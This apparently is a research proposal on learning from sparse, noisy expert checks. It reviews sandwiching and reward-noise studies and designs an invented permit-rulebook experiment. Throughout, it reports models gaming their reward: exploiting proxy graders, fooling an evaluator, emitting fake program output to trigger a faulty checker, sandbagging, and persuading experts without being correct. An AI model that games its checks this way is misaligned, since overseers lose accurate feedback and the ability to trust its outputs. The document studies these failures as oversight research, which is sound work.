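|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat its best score by about ten points. But the researchers left out one person from each group who had outscored the model without help. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which a real supervisor wouldn't have, and they didn't train the model on what people had learned from it.

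The answers the group was most confident in were still wrong 19 per cent of the time on MMLU and 12 per cent on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. If their verdicts had been used as rewards, training could have taught the model to sound plausible.

Experiments with people take a long time, so some researchers replace the non-experts with a weaker model. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, a weak model stands in for human supervisors, and a strong model stands in for the more capable systems they might later oversee. The paper measures success by the performance gap recovered, which is how much of the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's best possible score a method closes. Using a model in place of people makes an experiment easier to repeat many times, but a weak model's mistakes may not resemble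 a person's.

### Why the model has to be a novice

A standard sandwiching experiment tests whether non-experts can bring out what a model already knows. Bowman and colleagues expect the model to have "most or all of the skills or knowledge" for the task before anyone supervises it. They call a model capable if moderate fine-tuning or a few good examples would make it perform well. The sandbagging experiments, in which weak supervisors restored an ability that a model was hiding, have the same structure.

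To test learning, an experimenter needs a model that is less capable at the task than the people who check it. The experts must be able to recognise good work, and the model must lack the knowledge to produce it except by luck.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) points out that all-or-nothing rewards may give no signal to a model that almost never succeeds, so the model does need some lucky successes. With 2,000 checks, experts would find about 200 right answers at a success rate of 10 per cent, 20 at 1 per cent and two at 0.1 per cent.

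### A missing label is not a false label

Expert feedback can be sparse, noisy or both, and the two problems have different effects. *DE-Venus* (2026) similarly sorts training methods by how much supervision is available and how reliable it is.

| What happens to an answer | What training receives | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| No expert reads it | No label | The model learns nothing from it |
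| An expert reads it and makes a mistake | A false label | The model moves in the wrong direction |
| A cheap proxy, such as a small model, marks it | A label with systematic errors | The model may learn to exploit the proxy |

The software should leave unchecked answers out of the calculation, because giving them a reward of 0 treats them as wrong. If experts check 2 per cent of answers and all the others get 0, at least 98 per cent of right answers go unrewarded.

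GRPO also could not learn from scattered checks. If an expert checks only one answer in a group, GRPO has nothing to compare it with, so its advantage is zero. Experts should therefore check whole groups. With groups of 16, 2,000 checks cover only 125 groups, and at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, about two of those would contain a right answer.

### What a clean check is worth

A research team with limited money may have to choose between a few careful verdicts and many hasty ones. The following calculation, which is new, compares their value. Let s be the model's success rate, a the false-positive rate, and q the share of answers that receive a reward, so that q = a + J × s. Then

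value of a noisy label, in clean labels = J² × s(1 − s) / (q(1 − q))

Checker errors shrink the average difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers by a factor of J and change the reward variance from s(1 − s) to q(1 − q). The number of labels needed to detect a signal grows with the variance and falls with the square of the signal, which gives the formula. The formula also equals the squared correlation between the noisy verdicts and the true ones.

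The table turns the formula upside down, to show how many noisy labels it takes to match one clean check.

| Success rate | 10% errors each way | 1% false positives, 10% false negatives | 10% false negatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 15 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.1% | 142 | 14 | 1.1 |

When a model gets a task right half the time, quick expert checks are better value than careful ones if they cost less than two-thirds as much. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, they would have to cost less than 1 per cent as much, because false positives outnumber true rewards when success is rare. An expert who misses some good work but almost never approves bad work is nearly as useful as a perfect one.

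A second expert can remove most false positives with little extra reading. Suppose the second expert reads only the answers the first accepted, and the model is rewarded only if both accept. If their errors are independent, the false-positive rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, while the false-negative rate rises from 10 to 19 per cent. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, each label is then worth about 8.5 times as much, and the experts do only 10 per cent more reading.

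The benefit of repeated expert checks depends heavily on their errors being independent. Two experts with the same training may share a misconception, in which case the second check adds little. If an expert makes the same mistake every time, collecting more verdicts from that expert won't correct it.

### Proxies and the errors a model can exploit

In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, consistent checker errors could do far more harm than random ones. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on new sums after 500 training steps with each kind of error.

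| Checker error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Consistent false positives did lasting damage, but consistent false negatives mostly just delayed learning, as random errors did, because the models found ways around them. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

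The researchers explain the difference between the two trigger words using what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing a trigger. Answers that began with "Certainly" were usually sound, so rewarding the word made accuracy level off. Answers with "python" contained made-up program output, so rewarding them destroyed the skill. A rare trigger that appeared in bad answers tended to disappear because correct rewards counted against it.

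A novice-level model may lack that protection. If it almost never gets a task right, nearly every habit has a conditional advantage close to zero, so correct rewards would do little to discourage bad habits. An expert who is too easily impressed by fluent prose or technical vocabulary could have a large effect on such a model.

Egashira and colleagues also tested occasional access to a perfect checker, the closest their experiments come to spot checks. Using it on every tenth step was mostly enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the models kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted everything and had no further effect, and the models learned from the steps with the perfect checker.

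Even these sparse checks would take a lot of an expert's time. Each step used 256 answers, so a perfect check on every tenth step meant 12,800 verdicts, or about 2,100 hours at ten minutes each. The experiment may also have tested elicitation, which draws out an ability the model already has. Before training, Qwen solved 93.8 per cent of the sums at least once in 16 attempts when its answers were made less random, compared with 91.0 per cent after training with a perfect checker. But OLMo's score rose from 81.0 to 96.2 per cent.

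*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trains a model on a language model's written judgements instead of answer keys. The trained model eventually learned to fool its evaluator, but a small number of true labels stabilised training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that using a model's own majority answer as the label improved only models specialised in mathematics. A novice model would presumably give itself the least accurate labels.

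### Refreshing the proxy with expert judgements

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) comes closest to the design proposed here. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the first experiment for a proposed AI alignment project. Stronger Claude models played the expert and gave a written critique and a score for each output they read.

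A grader built from the same model as the one in training supplied the rewards. In the most successful version, the researchers paused training every few hundred steps, collected expert critiques of the model's latest outputs, and fine-tuned the grader on those critiques. Without these updates, the model soon found outputs that the grader overrated. The table shows each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement achieved when the expert scored every output.

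| Grader | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert guidance | 8% | 39% |
| Expert guidance in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on expert critiques | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

After a twentyfold reduction, training still requires thousands of expert judgements. The lightest fine-tuning schedule for Qwen used 3,000 critiques at the start and another 1,500 at each update. The critiques were important, because Qwen learned to exploit the grader within 200 steps of every update when the researchers trained it only on the expert's scores.

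This is encouraging for sparse supervision, but it is little evidence about whether the models learned anything new. Ye and Benton describe their aim as eliciting abilities, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a great many stories may already have been able to write good ones. Optimising the prompt achieved none of the possible improvement for Qwen and 25 per cent of it for Haiku, so prompting alone did not produce all of the improvement. But demonstrations or random rewards might have produced more of it.

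The expert was also a language model, and it judged the final outputs, so part of the rise could reflect outputs that match one Claude model's preferences. The exact savings are uncertain because each method had only one or two runs.

### Which answers to check

Experts might use their time better by choosing what to read. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They labelled 20 per cent of the problems with the true answer and the rest with the model's most common answer. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

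| True labels supplied | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, targeted | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

True labels for a random fifth of the problems produced almost no improvement. Targeted true labels brought the smallest and largest models within about one point of their results with full labelling, and the middle-sized model within about four.

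Better targeting is only part of the explanation, though. The targeted method also discarded problems whose majority answer looked unreliable, while the random method kept them all. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the problems with true labels, the random method and the other simple selection methods did better than when the training also included majority answers. Wrong majority answers were therefore doing harm that true labels on a fifth of the problems couldn't undo. An expert's random checks might be quite useful if the experimenter trained only on the answers the expert had checked.

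To choose problems, the researchers measured the gap between the advantages under the majority label and those under the true label. Computing this requires the true answer, so they trained a small classifier to predict the gap. The method would probably work less well for a novice model. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, the true label gives each an advantage of zero. The gap is then exactly 4 whenever some but not all of the answers match the majority label, so it can't be used to rank these groups. Groups containing a right answer that the majority missed have a gap of at least 5.7, but the classifier has to predict which groups those are, and a model that doesn't know the subject offers few clues.

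Ye and Benton found no benefit from targeting outputs on which the grader's scores varied most, or on which the grader disagreed with the expert, compared with selecting outputs at random. This conflicts less with Wang and colleagues' result than it appears to, because Ye and Benton were choosing a handful of examples for a grader's prompt, from a pool of about 100, while Wang and colleagues were choosing which of the model's training labels to correct.

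Judging research plans also takes more expert time than marking mathematics, because an expert has to read each plan, while a program can mark every attempt at a math problem once it has the correct answer.

### The proposed experiment

None of these studies gave a few fallible human verdicts to a model that lacked the knowledge for its task. The proposed experiment would do so in an invented field, permit decisions in an imaginary town. The model reads a one-page application and writes a short decision naming the offices that must approve it, with reasons. The rulebook has three rules. Each rule sorts applications into four types and assigns each type to one of ten offices.

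The prompt lists the offices but not the rules. Applications depend on one, two or all three rules, so a model that guesses uniformly at random will succeed 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent of the time, respectively. The experimenter would train a separate model on each kind of application, so that training on easy cases can't help with hard ones.

The experts are people who have studied the rulebook and passed a test on it. A program stores the correct decision for every application, and the experimenter hides these answers from both the experts and the training process. The experimenter uses them to measure the true reward throughout and to identify exactly when the experts were wrong.

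A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, and far less when nearly all the verdicts are the same. This limits how much even an ideal learner could learn from 2,000 verdicts while the success rate stays at its starting level.

| Hidden rules that apply | Starting success | Bits needed to specify the rules | Bits in 2,000 clean verdicts | Bits with 10% errors each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
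| One | 10% | 13 | 940 | 420 |
| Two | 1% | 27 | 160 | 50 |
| Three | 0.1% | 40 | 23 | 5 |

Real training uses only a small part of this information, although verdicts become more informative as the model succeeds more often. One rule should be easy to learn, and two should be a fair test. The model probably can't learn three with 2,000 checks unless it gets lucky early.

The experiment could use a small open model with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Two checks would confirm that it is a suitable novice. Without the rulebook, it should score no better than chance over several thousand attempts. With the rulebook in its prompt, it should score at least 90 per cent, which would show that it can understand the applications. Each repeat needs a new rulebook, because a model may favour certain office names, and these could match one set of rules by chance.

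### Check rates and expert errors

If a run produces 100,000 answers, check rates of 0.5, 2 and 10 per cent would mean 500, 2,000 and 10,000 verdicts. The experimenter would combine these rates with four kinds of expert:

- an expert who makes no mistakes
- an expert who rejects 10 per cent of right decisions at random
- an expert who misjudges 10 per cent of right decisions and 10 per cent of wrong ones at random
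- an expert who has misread one line of the rulebook and always accepts the same wrong office for that type of application

Ten per cent is a plausible error rate. Gupta and Joshi cite a weak language-model judge of medical answers that had 10.3 per cent false positives and 6.8 per cent false negatives, measured against a panel of stronger models. They also cite a comparison in which judges with at most 81 per cent accuracy left a model worse than before training, while judges with at least 92 per cent accuracy improved it. An expert with 90 per cent accuracy falls between these two groups.

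The expert with the misreading is the most realistic. Training should teach the model to make the same mistake, so its reward from the expert on that type of application would rise while its true reward fell to zero. If the mistake spread to other types, a small gap in an expert's knowledge would be more dangerous than we would expect from the expert's error rate.

### Comparing equal budgets

A fair comparison gives every method the same amount of expert time. The table assumes 330 hours per method, with 10 minutes for each careful check, 1 minute for each quick check and 20 minutes to write each worked example.

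| Use of expert time | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Few careful checks | 2,000 verdicts without errors |
| Many quick checks | 20,000 verdicts with 10% errors each way |
| Proxy with spot checks | 100,000 verdicts from a small grader, which the experimenter keeps retraining on 2,000 careful checks |
| Worked examples | 1,000 correct decisions to imitate |

The formula for the value of a noisy label predicts which of the first two methods should do better at each starting success rate. At 10 per cent, the 20,000 quick checks are worth about 7,800 careful ones, so they should easily beat the 2,000 careful checks. At 1 per cent they are worth about 1,300, and at 0.1 per cent only 140, so the careful checks should win. The two methods should do about equally well near 1.6 per cent. If quick checks won at every rate, noisy rewards would be more useful on unfamiliar tasks than the theory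 implies.

Results for the proxy, a grader built from the novice model, are harder to predict. It can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones until experts have trained it, but it then grades 50 times as many answers as they could. The experimenter should run this method both with verdicts alone and with written critiques. A critique can state the rule the model is missing, so it would teach efficiently but wouldn't test whether noisy rewards can teach the same thing. Worked examples have the same advantage. If they beat every kind of checking, experts would do better to demonstrate the work than to judge it.

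The experiment also needs the usual controls: a run with shuffled verdicts for each reward-based method, at least one run with an accurate verdict on every answer, and a copy of the model that has learned the rulebook and then had that knowledge locked behind a password.

Real people couldn't supply all of these verdicts. Four methods, three starting rates and five repeats make 60 runs, which would take about 20,000 hours of expert time, not counting controls. The experimenter could instead collect a few thousand human verdicts, measure their errors against the answer key, and write a program that reproduces the pattern. A few of the most informative runs could then use people throughout.

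### A blind final evaluation

At the end, a new panel of experts would judge decisions on applications that no model had seen. The decisions would come from every method, the untrained model and other experts, and the panel would see them in random order without knowing their source. Two people would mark each decision and its reasons separately, and a third would settle disagreements. With 200 decisions per method, a score near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven points, not counting differences between training runs.

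With the key, the experimenter can also compare how often the panel wrongly accepts decisions from the trained and untrained models. If the panel accepts more bad decisions after training, the model has become better at persuading experts, whether or not it has also become better at deciding correctly. Without the key, the experimenter could not distinguish the two kinds of improvement.

The experimenter should also set in advance the rules for excluding panel members. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out their two strongest participants made it harder to notice cases where the model's help was useless.

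### Finding tasks that are still new to a model

Strong models can now do so much expert work that even a natural task that experts find hard may be familiar to the model. Experiments can instead use small models, which may still be unable to do ordinary professional work. But a small model may score low because it is weak in general, rather than because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

No model can have hidden knowledge of an invented field, so the experiment works with models of any size. Running the same permit test on large models would show whether they need fewer expert checks to learn the same rules. The experimenter would have to watch for patterns in the rulebook that a strong model could guess, such as sending every food stall to the health office.

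One objection is that learning which office handles which application is closer to learning facts than to acquiring a skill. A follow-up could use a natural task that calls for judgement. The experimenter would plant one serious flaw in each of several hundred short statistical analyses, and a small model would have to find the flaw and explain why it matters. Statisticians would mark the explanations, and the known locations of the flaws would serve as a partial answer key. However, the model might have seen similar flaws in pretraining.

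Neither task reproduces the hardest feature of fuzzy work, which is that all the available experts may be wrong in the same way. If they are, the final panel will share the mistakes of the experts who supplied the rewards, and a model that learned those mistakes will pass the evaluation. Tasks with a hidden answer key can at least measure how readily a model learns a shared mistake from a few checks, which no evaluation by the same community of experts could reveal.
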